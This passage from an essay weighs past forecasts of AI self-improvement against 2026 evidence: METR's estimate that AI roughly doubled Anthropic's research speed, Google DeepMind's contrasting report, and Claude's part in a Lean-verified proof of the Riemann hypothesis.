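| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Simply enlarging language models probably won't produce human-level AI. AI will have little effect on the economy until it can bypass it. |
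| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI will gradually do more AI research, and the world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025. |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | In two to ten years, AI will begin improving itself in a loop that ends with extremely capable models. AI companies will be among the first to put new models to use. |

The clearest evidence of such a loop comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is based on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

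Alexander's side had predicted that AI would speed up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected AI's role in research to grow, but they wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI. That claim is harder to defend after METR's estimate. Still, a doubling of research speed is far from an explosion. In the bottleneck model, speed would only double if AI did half the work almost instantly and the other half took as long as before.

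In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported finding no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed one new model's unusually good result to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Hanson would have expected this, as would Narayanan and Kapoor. But in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

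The two companies used different measures, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains made after the October report. Either way, similar tools may speed up one company's research more than another's, just as the value of a new weapon depended on the army that used it.

Anthropic's results also bear on whether one company could get far ahead. Anthropic left out of the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. Hanson's argument against a single winner depends on rivals being able to copy improvements, which secrecy makes harder. But Kapoor and Narayanan think that determined rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months.

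On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

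The proof counts against Chollet's claim that a superhuman AI would probably achieve no more than a clever person today. Claude had a mathematician's help, but generations of clever people had failed to find a proof. The result also casts some doubt on Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that GPT-3's talent for rearranging what it had read gave it no ability to do science, because today's leading models descend from systems like GPT-3, though with far more computing power and additional training in reasoning. Hanson's emphasis on content and computing power has held up better than the idea that progress would require a radically new design. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics.

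The proof also depended on an institution. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. Lean's users have spent years building the software and a shared library of mathematics, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Other mathematicians could therefore trust the proof without reading every line or relying on the company's word.

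Both sides should expect AI to advance quickly at proving theorems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* names theorem proving as one of the well-structured tasks on which more computing power greatly improves performance. A proof also needs no factory, patients or change in the law, whereas a new drug has to go through years of trials, however quickly an AI designs it.
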